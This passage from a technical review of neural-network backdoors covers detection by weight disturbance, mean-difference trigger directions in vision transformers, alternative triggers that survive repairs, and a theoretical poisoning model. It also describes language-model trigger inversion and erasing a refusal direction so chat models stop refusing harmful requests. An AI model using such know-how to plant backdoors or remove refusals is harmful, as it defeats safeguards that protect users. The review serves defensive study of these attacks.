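2. Learn the mask on the undisturbed network, with the size penalty.
3. Run clean pictures through the disturbed network, passing only the remainder, (1 − m) ⊙ h(x), to the head.
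4. Report a backdoor if the predictions pile up on one label.

The idea is that a planted shortcut to the target label is an easy way to cause errors, so the disturbance tends to activate it. In a clean network, the errors are spread across the classes. In a small fully connected network with a patch backdoor, 3,607 of 5,000 clean pictures ended up with the target label, compared with 419 in the version without a backdoor.

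BAN classified 97.22% of the networks correctly across three architectures, with no false alarms among 60 clean ones. The repaired BTI-DBF scored 86.39% and UNICORN 78.61%. BAN took 56 seconds per ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10, compared with 77 for BTI-DBF. BAN detects whether a network is susceptible to being pushed towards one label. Unlike its predecessors, it never reconstructs a trigger, so there is nothing to compare with the attacker's trigger.

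For removal, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned networks to give correct labels even with the disturbance in place. Across five attacks, the average success rate fell from 99.32% to 2.21%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.80% to 92.43%. Fine-tuning based on BTI-DBF left an average success rate of 24.47%, almost entirely because it had no effect on blended images. BAN's procedure also worked on three all-to-all attacks, where it left a success rate of 1.21%. These attacks violate Corollary 1, but that poses no particular problem for a method that doesn't assume a single target label. All these figures concern the planted trigger, and *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) examines whether other triggers survive such defences.

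Xu and colleagues acknowledge that BAN, like FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF, uses a fixed mask over neurons, which doesn't always separate benign features from backdoor features.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Later tests found further problems with recovered triggers. *REFINE* (2025) ran BTI-DBF on CIFAR-10 and recovered a patch trigger well. When the trigger was a blended image, the recovered pattern differed greatly from the planted one and worked poorly for cleaning triggered pictures. The original BTI-DBF paper had reported an attack success rate of only 1.00% after cleaning pictures with that kind of trigger. *REFINE* argues from this discrepancy that defenders should abandon inversion, because a defender who knows nothing about the attack can't tell a good reconstruction from a bad one.

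*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) still uses inversion, but with unrelated pictures instead of clean ones from the original task. It examines CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, after someone has adapted it by tuning the text prompt. It classified 47 of 50 networks correctly, but 40 of the 50 had backdoors, so flagging all of them would have scored 80%. The AUROC, which is more informative, was 0.973 for *CLIP-Inspector* and 0.495 for Neural Cleanse, which is no better than chance. However, Neural Cleanse had to use the same unrelated pictures, which it was not designed to do.

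Wang and colleagues left language models to future work. One advantage of text is that the words a search returns can be compared exactly with the planted trigger. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) criticises several earlier inversion methods for language models because none had shown that it recovers the true trigger. It also warns that some words naturally push a model towards a given response, so a search has to exclude them. These words are like the antler patterns that made clean image networks output "deer".

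*CSO-LLM* (2026) applies the stricter test to models from the Qwen3 and Flan-T5 families. Competing methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" in only some combinations of model, dataset and poisoning rate. They fell much further behind the paper's own method on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously".

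## Vision transformers: the average shift caused by the trigger

When an inversion method returns a poor direction, either the search has failed or the network has no good direction to find. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) avoided the search by assuming that the trigger is known. They ran the same images through a backdoored network with and without the trigger, averaged the change in the activations, and tested whether that average controls the backdoor.

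### Patches, tokens and the residual stream

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels cut into patches 16 pixels wide gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in all. The network turns each patch's pixels into a token's vector and adds a second vector encoding the patch's position. In the Base version, each token's vector has 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers.

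The network also adds one token that doesn't correspond to any patch, the [CLS] token (short for "class"). It starts out the same for every picture, and after the last layer the classifier head uses only this token.

Each layer has two steps. The first, attention, lets each token take in information from the others. In the second, a small network processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to the token's vector in the residual stream. A patch trigger in the corner therefore at first affects only the few tokens that cover the corner, and attention has to carry its effect to the [CLS] token before the trigger can change the label.

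### The mean-difference direction

For N pictures, the average shift at layer l is

r = (1/N) Σ (h(x̃ᵢ) − h(xᵢ)),

where h runs from the input to layer l. Because each triggered picture is compared with its own clean version, the ordinary content largely cancels. If the trigger shifts three pictures by (0, 0, 5), (1, 0, 4) and (−1, 0, 6), then r is (0, 0, 5).

Karayalçin and colleagues compute r in two ways. The [CLS] version uses only that token's vector, so r has 768 numbers in the Base network. The all-token version has a separate average shift for every token, so r has 151,296 numbers when there are 197 tokens.

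Unlike UNICORN's compromised direction, r has a sign, because it points from clean to triggered, and a length, which measures how far the trigger moves a typical picture. But opposite shifts cancel. If a trigger moves one picture by (5, 1) and another by (−5, 1), r is (0, 1), although both pictures moved mainly along the first axis. UNICORN's formula, if read as an average of absolute changes, returns the first axis.

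This approach is based on a finding about language models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, subtracted the mean activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones. In 13 chat models, erasing the resulting direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding the difference made them refuse harmless ones. However, a direction that controls a behaviour need not be the only one that does. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed the direction separately for eleven kinds of refusal and got clearly different directions, although steering along them had much the same effect on how often the model refused.

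### Steering

Karayalçin and colleagues test whether the network uses r by changing its activations as it runs, since a correlation between the trigger and r would not show this. They add r to the activations of clean pictures, which should switch the backdoor on, and subtract it from those of triggered pictures, which should switch it off. Most of the networks came from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models. They were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) or Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes), with 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data poisoned.

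| Averages over 33 networks | All tokens | [CLS] only |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures given the target label after adding r | 93.7% | 67.6% |
| Triggered pictures given their true label after subtracting r | 53.8% | 21.3% |

Adding the shift works much better than subtracting it. Part of the gap is unavoidable because these networks label only 82.8% of clean pictures correctly, so subtraction can't be expected to restore the correct label for more than about that share. Averaging probably explains the rest. If r has length 5 but a particular picture moved by 8, subtracting r leaves a shift of 3. Adding r to switch the backdoor on requires less precision, because the shift only has to be large enough.

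Another reason steering [CLS] alone is weaker is that in the earlier layers the other tokens still carry the trigger, so attention can copy it back into [CLS] after the subtraction.

The all-token result is also less surprising than it looks, at least when the shift is added in the first layers. The network computes the initial tokens from the pixels by a linear formula, so the average shift there is the trigger patch minus the average picture content underneath it, converted into token form. Adding this shift to a clean picture is nearly the same as pasting in the trigger. The problem in the last layers is that the network is already moving every triggered picture toward the target label. Adding the average difference between clean trucks and clean frogs there would probably also make the network classify many trucks as frogs. Steering is most informative in the middle layers, where the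 shift is neither a copy of the trigger nor a copy of the label.

### Orthogonalisation

The second test changes the network's weights. Let W be a matrix that writes into the residual stream. Orthogonalisation replaces it with

W − r rᵀW.

Here rᵀW is the part of W's output that lies along r, and multiplying it by r gives a matrix that can be subtracted from W. This requires r to have as many entries as one token's vector, so the all-token version doesn't fit.

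Karayalçin and colleagues print the formula without saying that r must have length 1, but it fails otherwise. What the new matrix writes along r is

rᵀ(W − r rᵀW) = (1 − |r|²) rᵀW,

which is zero for every W only if |r| is 1. Arditi and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the scaled vector its own symbol.

Suppose r = (0.6, 0.8) and W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). Then:

1. rᵀW = (0.6·2 + 0.8·1, 0.6·1 + 0.8·3) = (2, 3).
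2. r rᵀW has the rows (1.2, 1.8) and (1.6, 2.4).
3. Subtracting this from W leaves the rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.6).

The new matrix's first column has component 0.6·0.8 − 0.8·0.6 = 0 along r, and its second has −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. If r were the unscaled vector (3, 4), which points the same way but has length 5, the factor 1 − |r|² would be −24, so the edited matrix's output along r would be 24 times as large as before, in the opposite direction.

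Steering subtracts a fixed amount, whereas orthogonalisation stops the edited matrices from writing anything along r, for clean pictures as well as triggered ones. That makes it a harder test, because the network has to classify clean pictures without the direction. On average, the attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. The average attack success rate must leave out some weak backdoors, because three networks with patch triggers on CIFAR-100 started at 39.5%, 78.7% and 85.8%, which alone would have kept the mean of 33 networks below 97.7%.

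The next table gives the results for CIFAR-100 with 5% of the data poisoned. The SSBA attack hides a different, nearly invisible pattern in each picture, and the TrojanNN attack uses a patch designed to excite chosen neurons. The last column is the share of clean pictures from the target class that the network still classifies correctly.

| Trigger | Attack success rate, before and after | Triggered pictures given their true label, after | Clean accuracy, before and after | Target class recognised, before and after |
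|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 78.7%, 0.0% | 80.7% | 81.5%, 81.8% | 91%, 70% |
| Blended image | 99.5%, 53.9% | 22.8% | 82.5%, 81.9% | 92%, 81% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 75.8%, 0.0% | 69.8% | 71.4%, 70.9% | 75%, 14% |
| SSBA | 98.0%, 0.1% | 73.6% | 82.3%, 82.8% | 89%, 74% |
| Colour quantisation (BPP) | 98.2%, 0.0% | 64.0% | 71.9%, 71.7% | 73%, 38% |
| TrojanNN | 99.7%, 0.0% | 55.7% | 83.1%, 81.6% | 90%, 0% |

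The blended image on CIFAR-100 is the clear exception, since more than half of the triggered pictures still got the target label. Blended images were also hard for FeatureRE and BTI-DBF to remove in the BAN experiments. This may be because a faint picture spread over the whole image changes the activations along several directions, so deleting one is not enough.

The last column is more worrying than the small loss of clean accuracy suggests. After the edit, the TrojanNN network recognised none of the 100 test pictures from the target class, and the warping network recognised 14. With 100 classes, losing one completely lowers average accuracy by only one percentage point. The deleted direction evidently carried both the trigger and much of what these networks use to recognise genuine members of the target class, which is plausible because the trigger is meant to make a picture look like one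 to the network.

Some of the damage may be overcorrection. Before the edit, the warping network gave the target label too often, and fewer than half of the clean pictures that received it belonged to that class. After the edit, 93.3% did. But a network that had lost only its backdoor should still recognise most of the class.

The same kind of overlap appears in language models. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) cites the work on vision transformers and also assumes a known trigger. In one of its tests, deleting the backdoor direction alone made harmful answers 14 percentage points more frequent, because that direction overlapped with the directions that control refusal. The paper's method deletes the backdoor direction while protecting four refusal directions. Across six attacks, it lowered the average attack success rate from about 99% to 1.7% in one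 model and 5.0% in another.

### Where the direction appears

Steering at each layer in turn shows roughly by which layer the network has moved the trigger's effect into the [CLS] token. This happens earlier for warping, SSBA and colour quantisation than for fixed, visible triggers. Karayalçin and colleagues explain that these stealthy attacks make small changes all over the picture, so each token can detect them separately, while detecting the other triggers depends more on position. Networks backdoored with the same attack generally behaved alike.

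They also trained two other transformer designs, DeiT-S and Swin-S, on Tiny-ImageNet. Swin-S has no [CLS] token, so they used the average over all tokens instead. With a patch trigger, steering all tokens worked from the earliest layers, but steering [CLS] worked only in the last few layers. With a warping trigger, steering all tokens began to work a few layers in, and steering [CLS] began to work around the middle layers.

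This difference fits the way the two triggers change pixels. A patch puts the same content in the same place in every picture, so its average shift is meaningful from the start. A warp moves each picture's existing content, so the pixel changes largely cancel when averaged over many pictures. An average shift can represent the warp only after the network has computed something like "this picture is warped", which doesn't depend on the particular content. Warping therefore gives better evidence than a patch that the network itself builds a common direction for the trigger.

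### Adversarial examples and the backdoor direction

An ordinary adversarial attack doesn't need a trigger, but in a backdoored network it might happen to use the same shortcut as the trigger. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reported that adversarial examples made from clean pictures tend to receive the backdoor's target label, whatever the backdoor attack or dataset. If so, a defender could identify the target label from the network's errors on these examples.

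Karayalçin and colleagues tested this with PGD, which changes the pixels step by step in the direction that increases the network's error. They let each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 and took five steps. For each picture, they used cosine similarity to compare the shift in the [CLS] token with r. The table shows results for CIFAR-100 networks with 10% of the data poisoned, using 3,200 pictures for each network.

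| Trigger | Pictures that PGD moved to the target label | Similarity to r at layer 7, those pictures and the rest | Similarity to r at layer 11, those pictures and the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour quantisation | 1,327 | 0.84, 0.21 | 0.87, 0.12 |
| Patch (BadNets) | 243 | 0.08, 0.08 | 0.29, −0.02 |
| Warping | 128 | 0.72, −0.18 | 0.73, −0.06 |
| TrojanNN | 22 | 0.15, 0.14 | 0.38, 0.00 |

Only colour quantisation sent a large share of the errors to the target class. With a patch or a warp, other classes received about as many errors as the target, so a defender couldn't have identified it. The earlier claim was better supported on CIFAR-10, where between 16% and 38% of the pictures were classified as the target at the same poisoning rate. But CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so the target would receive about 11% even if the errors were spread evenly.

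PGD sent few pictures to the target label of the warping network, but those that reached it had usually moved along r by the middle of the network, so PGD had found the same shift that the trigger causes. In the patch networks, the pictures that reached the target label were no closer to r at layer 7 than the others. They moved towards it only near the output, as any picture given that label would. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that PGD can imitate a subtle trigger within its small pixel budget but can't reproduce a conspicuous patch. The results for SSBA on Tiny-ImageNet support this explanation. At the 10% poisoning rate, PGD sent 2,224 of 3,200 pictures to the target label, and their similarity to r at layer 7 was 0.80, against 0.27 for the rest.

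A similarity far from zero can come from the general effect of pixel noise, so it is essential to compare the two groups of pictures. In the first layer of the SSBA network on CIFAR-100, the average similarity was about −0.6 even for pictures that didn't reach the target label.

The reverse test runs 15 steps of PGD on triggered pictures. According to the paper, between about 20% and 50% of them returned to their original class. The top of that range, from TrojanNN, is doubtful because the paper's summary gives 45.9% for the network with 5% poisoning, while its detailed counts give 192 of 3,200 pictures, or 6%. In the later layers, the shifts pointed strongly against r, often with a similarity below −0.5. The similarity was mostly about the same whether or not the picture regained its original label. PGD had to undo the trigger's effect to move pictures away from the target label, which may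 explain an earlier finding that triggered pictures take more steps to flip than clean ones.

These runs also provide a second measure of when the trigger reaches [CLS]. In CIFAR-100 networks with 1% poisoning, the average similarity among pictures that regained their original label was already −0.40 at layer 5 and −0.56 at layer 6 for warping. For the BadNets patch, it fell from −0.02 at layer 7 to −0.50 at layer 8. For the input-dependent trigger, it stayed close to zero from layer 6 to layer 10, then fell to −0.47 at layer 11. This agrees with the steering results, in which the patch's effect also appears late and rather suddenly.

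### What a known trigger allows

The main limitation is that computing r requires the trigger. Someone who has downloaded a suspect network has no triggered pictures to average. They could use a trigger recovered by inversion, but r would then be the average shift caused by the recovered trigger, which may differ from the real one.

Knowing the trigger is an advantage, however, for studying how backdoors work. The direction is computed from the attacker's own trigger, so it can't be an unrelated way of fooling the network, as a trigger recovered by UNICORN might be. The two interventions show that the direction has a causal role, because adding the shift usually produces the target label and deleting the direction usually stops the planted trigger from working. They show this for warping and colour quantisation too, where UNICORN's swap test left a gap in the evidence. They don't show that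 r represents only the trigger, and the lost target classes are good evidence that it often represents something else as well. They also don't show whether some other trigger would still work after the deletion. The definition of r doesn't depend on transformers, so the same average can be computed in convolutional networks.

### A detector that uses only the weights

Karayalçin and colleagues also tried to use the early appearance of stealthy triggers to detect backdoors without the trigger or any images. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, an early layer can write directly in the direction that the classifier head later reads as the target label. A backdoor that does this might be detectable from the early layers' weights.

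For each class i, let cᵢ be the row of the head that computes its score. The product cᵢᵀW lists how strongly each input of an early matrix W pushes towards class i. The detector takes the absolute values over the first few layers and counts those above a threshold t. (The printed formula counts them, while the accompanying text adds up their values.) It then compares the two highest-scoring classes:

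Z = (s_top − s_second) / max(standard deviation of the other scores, t).

The t in the denominator prevents division by zero when only one class ever exceeds the threshold. A Z above 3 counts as a sign of a backdoor. For example, if the top class scores 12, the next scores 3, and the standard deviation is 1.5, which is larger than t, then Z is (12 − 3) / 1.5 = 6 and the detector flags the top class.

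The test takes about a minute per network. It finds warping and colour quantisation easily, and for warping the correct class stood out over many choices of threshold and number of layers. SSBA is a borderline case that shows up with fewer of those choices, so a defender, who has to choose in advance, could miss it. The test does not clearly detect patch triggers such as TrojanNN. Neural Cleanse has the opposite weakness, so the two might complement each other. Karayalçin and colleagues concede that an attacker who controls the training could evade the test fairly easily.

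## Backdoor regions and alternative triggers

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues treat a backdoor as a region of activation space. The trigger that the attacker planted produces activations in that region, but so can alternative triggers, which are changes to the image that look different from the planted one. A repair that blocks the planted trigger can therefore leave alternative triggers working. Researchers usually test a defence with only the planted trigger and count the backdoor as removed if that trigger stops working, a test that Abad, Franch and colleagues argue is too narrow.

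The hard part is showing that it is the same backdoor, because adversarial examples fool networks without backdoors too.

### A region in activation space

Abad and colleagues define a trigger as a function that changes an input only slightly and makes the network output the target label with high probability. In symbols, for small numbers δ and η,

‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ δ and P(M(x̃) = y_t) ≥ 1 − η.

The function may change each picture differently, so the definition covers warps and input-dependent triggers as well as patches. But it also covers attacks on clean networks. If a search procedure can find, for almost any picture, a small change that makes a clean network output "frog", running that procedure counts as a trigger for "frog".

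The backdoor region is meant to rule this out. Abad and colleagues first describe it as a subset of the activation vectors that the network assigns to the target label, so ordinary pictures of the target class can lie outside it. Later they let it contain all of those vectors. Then a clean picture of a frog lies in the backdoor region of any network whose target label is "frog", and a clean network has such a region for every label.

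The labels can't separate the two kinds of vector at the layer the paper uses. Abad and colleagues cut the network after the final pooling step, so h(x) has 512 numbers and, in a ResNet-18, the head g is a single linear layer. Each comparison between two labels then has the form u·z > c, so the vectors with the target label form a convex set. If this set contains the activations of a clean frog and of a triggered truck, it also contains every point on the line segment between them. Setting a boundary between the clean frogs and the backdoor therefore requires a further condition.

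A natural definition of the backdoor region is the set of activations with a large projection along the mean-difference direction u, which Abad and colleagues compute from clean and triggered pictures. They describe the activations of clean pictures outside the target class as varying little along u. The trigger shifts these activations along u, and a repair moves them back towards their clean values. But the head may still give a high target score to any activation far along u, so a different change to the picture could exploit the same direction.

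### Moving along the direction

To check that u controls the label, Abad and colleagues took 100 random CIFAR-10 pictures and a ResNet-18 with a BadNets patch backdoor. They moved each picture's clean activation vector along u by a fraction q of the distance that the trigger moves it:

z(q) = h(x) + q·|h(x̃) − h(x)|·u.

The printed formula omits the distance, though the text defines it. The average probability of the target label was about 7% at q = 0, about 90% at q = 0.6 and nearly 100% at q = 1, and stayed there up to q = 1.5. The pictures differed widely when q was between 0.3 and 0.7.

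A few of the 100 pictures probably belonged to the target class, which would explain the initial 7%. The paper compares that figure with random guessing among ten classes, but the network had classified these pictures correctly, so its answers weren't random.

The test confirms that the average shift works as a switch at this layer, much as steering did in the vision transformers. The smooth rise is less informative, because a linear head produces one along any direction that favours the target label. Suppose a rival label leads the target by 6 points on the clean picture, and the full shift changes the gap by 14. With only these two labels, the target's probability is

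1 / (1 + e^(6 − 14q)),

which is 0.2% at q = 0, 92% at q = 0.6 and 99.97% at q = 1. Moving from the average clean truck to the average clean frog would give a curve of the same shape. Abad and colleagues also conclude that small steps along u are enough to flip the prediction, but 0.6 of everything the trigger does is not a small step.

### Other triggers after a repair

The search for alternative triggers starts from a clean picture and adjusts its pixels, within a limit, to increase both the probability of the target label and the shift along u. Abad and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 networks after two repairs, BAN and attention distillation. BAN fine-tunes the network while disturbing its weights. Attention distillation fine-tunes the network so that its intermediate layers respond to the same parts of a picture as those of a clean "teacher" network.

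| Planted trigger | After BAN: planted trigger | After BAN: search | After distillation: planted trigger | After distillation: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended image | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Warping | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-dependent | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

A clean network has a rate of about 10% when the test pictures include the target class. The repairs therefore removed almost all of the planted triggers' effect, except for the input-dependent trigger after BAN. However, the search still succeeded on most pictures. Abad and colleagues conclude that the backdoor survived.

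They also tried the simplest repair for a known trigger, fine-tuning the network on triggered pictures with their correct labels. This again reduced the success rate of most planted triggers to close to chance but left many alternative triggers working. They then fine-tuned on pictures altered by the search and ran the search again. The new search still succeeded more than 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 networks with patch, blended or warping backdoors.

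Abad and colleagues take this result as a sign that the region is broad, so blocking one trigger leaves many others that still reach it. But one would expect the same result without any backdoor, because fine-tuning on altered pictures with their correct labels is a crude form of adversarial training, and a network trained to resist one batch of adversarial examples often fails on the next.

### The missing clean network

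As with UNICORN, these success rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same search succeeds on a network that never had a backdoor. If it also succeeds on 80% of pictures there, BAN may have removed the backdoor completely, but if it succeeds on only 10%, BAN has removed little more than the response to one trigger.

The paper doesn't report this comparison. Abad and colleagues trained clean networks but tested them only with the planted triggers, which produced the target label about as often as chance. The search differs because it designs a new change for each picture to produce the target label, and image classifiers trained in the ordinary way are usually vulnerable to such attacks. The teacher network used for distillation had been trained on clean data and could have served as a control.

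Some of the paper's results fit the ordinary explanation. Abad and colleagues also ran a plain targeted attack, which rewards the target label but not the shift along u. With the largest pixel limit, it succeeded on 99.9% of pictures for the patch network on CIFAR-10, against 99.8% for the guided search. Across three datasets and four kinds of trigger, the guided search never did better, and at worst it was 5.4 percentage points lower. If the backdoor direction were the easiest way to reach the target label, one might expect the guided search to do better, although success rates near 100% leave little room for improvement.

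The input-dependent backdoor on CIFAR-10 had a planted trigger that worked 88.3% of the time, but with the smallest pixel limit the plain attack succeeded on only 22.3% of pictures, compared with at least 97% for the other three networks. So a working backdoor doesn't guarantee that small changes of other kinds will work. This planted trigger alters pictures drastically, with a structural similarity to the originals of only 0.01, so perhaps small changes can't move the activations far enough. That would fit the idea of a region, but the result counts against the claim that backdoor training inevitably creates alternative triggers, at least small ones.

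Whether the alternative triggers are small depends on the measure. On CIFAR-10, their structural similarity to the clean pictures was about 0.25 for the patch network, while the patch itself scored 0.94 and UNICORN requires at least 0.85. By a second measure, based on another network's features, the changes were well below the level people notice. The structural similarity hardly changed with the pixel limit, which is odd and makes that measurement a little doubtful.

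Other studies have included clean networks as controls. *UNIT* (2024) compared the activations of selected neurons on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered pictures. The two sets of activations differed clearly in backdoored networks but were indistinguishable in a clean ResNet-18 tested with a BadNets trigger. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) tested how easily small disturbances to neurons cause errors, and also controlled for class imbalance. Poisoning had enlarged the target class to 7,250 pictures, compared with 4,750 for each other class, and this imbalance might have made the network fragile. A clean network trained on equally unbalanced data had almost the same error rate as an ordinary clean network, while backdoored networks had higher error rates, so the backdoor itself was responsible for the increase.

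### Does an ordinary attack find the backdoor?

An untargeted attack is designed only to make the network misclassify an input, whatever the wrong label is. If the backdoor makes misclassification easy, untargeted attacks should often produce the backdoor's target label even though they don't select for it.

*Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compares how clean and backdoored networks misclassify adversarially altered pictures. The clean network's errors were spread about evenly over the wrong classes. The backdoored networks gave more than 40% of the altered pictures the target label, whichever label that was. The internal features of these pictures also resembled those of triggered pictures. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* reports the same figure.

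Abad and colleagues found the opposite. In their CIFAR-10 networks, the target label was among the least common results of an untargeted attack, and with a warping backdoor only 1.03% of pictures received it. Karayalçin and colleagues found that results concentrated on the target label for some triggers but not others, so the effect evidently depends on the backdoor, and probably also on the training. Abad and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them for at most 20 passes through the data. Their ResNet-18 networks had a clean accuracy of about 79% on CIFAR-10, much lower than in most other experiments on that dataset.

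Their explanation is that an untargeted attack crosses the nearest boundary between labels, and that the backdoor region isn't near most pictures. They rightly conclude that an even spread of errors doesn't prove that a network is clean. The explanation also implies that these backdoors were not an especially easy way to reach a wrong label. A targeted attack that reaches the target label may have done so through the backdoor or by an ordinary route.

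### Evidence from alignment

Abad and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They write that a network can classify a picture of a cat as a "dog" either through the backdoor or through the features it normally uses for dogs. They use alignment to tell these apart, meaning how closely the shift in activations points along u.

The guided search has high alignment by design, because it rewards a shift along u. The plain targeted attack has no such reward, and its alignment was lower in every setting. The paper still describes the two as similar, and infers that the backdoor region is large enough for different searches to end up in it. The plain attack's alignment is the paper's best evidence that attacks use the backdoor, because that attack was run without any information about u.

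However, u may contain ordinary features of the target class. Suppose one neuron responds to frogs and another to the trigger, and the trigger shifts their activations by (3, 4) on average, so u is (0.6, 0.8). An ordinary adversarial change that raises the frog neuron by 5 and leaves the trigger neuron alone has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with u, even though it doesn't use the backdoor. This overlap is likely just before the final layer, where triggered pictures lay close to clean members of the target class in the network measured by *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*.

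One could first remove the ordinary part of u. In the example, the frog direction is (1, 0), and removing it from u leaves (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) when scaled to length 1. The trigger still moves the activations by 4 along this direction, while the ordinary attack doesn't move them along it. Measuring alignment in an earlier layer would also help. In tests by Karayalçin and colleagues, the attacks that reached the target label followed the backdoor direction in the middle layers when the backdoor's trigger was a warp, but not when it was a patch. Alternative triggers may therefore exploit some backdoors and bypass others.

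### The announced proof

According to the abstract, the paper proves that alternative triggers exist and are an inevitable consequence of backdoor training. The argument in the text is conditional. If a shift along the trigger's direction strongly influences the target label's score, then any change to the image that causes a similar shift makes the target label more likely. This does not establish that another small change causes such a shift. For that step, the paper offers what it calls an interpretation, which is that the network compresses its inputs, so several inputs can produce the same shift. The appendices contain no proof of this step.

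A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, which the network compresses into an activation vector of 512. Around any triggered picture, there are therefore at least 2,560 independent directions in which a tiny change to the pixels leaves the activations approximately the same. But the resulting pictures may all still contain the yellow square. The count doesn't show that any of them is a slightly altered clean picture without the square, and the same count applies to clean networks.

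The Trojan Square network provides better evidence that alternative triggers exist. In it, Neural Cleanse recovered a trigger much smaller than the planted one and in a different part of the image. That single pattern worked on images in general, and the labels without a backdoor had no trigger as small. Abad and colleagues say that a universal alternative trigger would be the strongest evidence for their view, but they leave the search for one to future work. Such triggers can evidently exist before a repair, but it is not yet known whether they also survive BAN or distillation.

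### How much of the success comes from poisoning

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, study a model simple enough that they can calculate a trigger's effect with and without poisoned data. The model has two classes. Source inputs scatter around a mean μ and target inputs around −μ, with the same Gaussian noise. The attacker adds αv to a fraction π of the source inputs and gives them the target label. Here v is a unit vector and α is the strength of the trigger.

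Whitening gives the noise a variance of 1 in every direction. Three numbers then describe the geometry: S is the length of μ, T is the length of v, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. The alignment ρ measures how closely the trigger's direction matches the ordinary difference between the classes.

Without poisoned data, training produces a linear classifier that checks on which side of zero an input lies along μ. A triggered source input has an average projection of S + αTρ along that direction, with a variance of 1. The clean classifier therefore gives it the target label with probability

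Φ(−S − αTρ),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. For S = 1.5 and αT = 5, the results are as follows.

| Alignment ρ | Success without any poisoned data |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003% |
| 0 | 6.7% |
| −0.5 | 84.1% |
| −1 | 99.98% |

At ρ = 0, the trigger has no effect on the clean classifier, whose error rate stays at 6.7%. At negative ρ, the trigger makes an input look more like the target class, which Seddik and Seddik say is not a backdoor.

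The search for alternative triggers lacks a control without poisoning. It needs one because a search that rewards the target label will move inputs towards negative ρ whenever ordinary features allow it. The backdoor's contribution is the difference between the success rates with and without poisoning. This contribution is a matter of degree, since a change to an input can benefit from both the backdoor and ordinary features.

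To represent a network that learns a response to the trigger, Seddik and Seddik use a single neuron,

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c,

which gives the target label when f(x) is negative. The neuron squares the projection length u·x, so it can learn to detect inputs that lie far along u. For a given u, the attack success rate has an exact formula:

E[Φ(−(A₀ + bz + (β/2)z²)/σ)].

E is the average over a standard normal variable z, which represents noise along u. A₀ is the value of f at the mean of the triggered inputs, b is the slope of f along u at that point, and σ is the effect of noise in other directions. The training problem reduces to five linear equations, so one can calculate all of these from the geometry, π and α.

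Without poison, β is zero and the neuron has no detector. With a small poisoned fraction, ρ = 0 and u pointing along the whitened trigger,

β ≈ −π(αT)²(1 + 2S²) / (2(1 + S²)).

Training on the poisoned data therefore creates the detector. A triggered input has a projection of about αT, so the squared term lowers f by an amount proportional to π(αT)⁴. In a linear classifier, the corresponding effect is proportional only to π(αT)². If the poisoned fraction falls by a factor of 100, a linear classifier needs a trigger ten times as strong for the same success rate, while the quadratic neuron needs one about 3.2 times as strong.

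T is large when clean inputs vary little along v. A variance of 4 along v gives T = 0.5, and a variance of 1/4 gives T = 2. The paper's prose reverses this relationship, but its formula is clear. A trigger therefore needs the least strength in a direction where clean data barely vary, which agrees with Abad and colleagues' description of a thin cloud.

Even in this model, the network's direction doesn't exactly match the trigger's. When Seddik and Seddik trained u as well, the cosine between u and the whitened trigger was 0.95 for a fairly weak trigger and 0.64, or an angle of about 50 degrees, for a strong one. The attack with the strong trigger was still nearly as successful as with the best possible u.

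The checks on image data are weaker than they appear. Seddik and Seddik measured the class means and covariances of three image datasets, then drew Gaussian samples with those values, so the good match with the theory doesn't show that it holds for real images. Their table also lists a clean accuracy on MNIST of 97% for the quadratic neuron and 85% for the linear classifier, although the two should be nearly equal under the theory. In a separate test, networks that could adapt their features during training needed weaker triggers than networks with frozen features, which supports the general claim.

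Applying ρ to a real backdoored network is harder. In the model, μ comes from clean data, but in a trained network, the poison has already influenced the weights that produce both the class directions and the trigger direction, so one can't calculate ρ directly from the activations.

### Backdoors as strong features

Comparing success with and without poisoned data requires knowing which data are poisoned. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that one can't identify poisoned data from the dataset alone. They pasted realistic hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on these images tended to label other pictures as cats when a hat was added. A dataset in which cats happened to wear hats could have had the same effect without an attacker.

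They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture often makes an ImageNet classifier output "tennis ball", even with unmodified training data. They say that most definitions would count this as a backdoor attack. It isn't one by Seddik and Seddik's criterion, because a clean network already responds to the tennis ball. The disagreement is over whether an attacker must have planted a backdoor or whether any feature an attacker can use counts as one. The first meaning is the relevant one for someone worried about tampering, but someone who wants a reliable classifier also has reason to worry about features the network learned from clean data.

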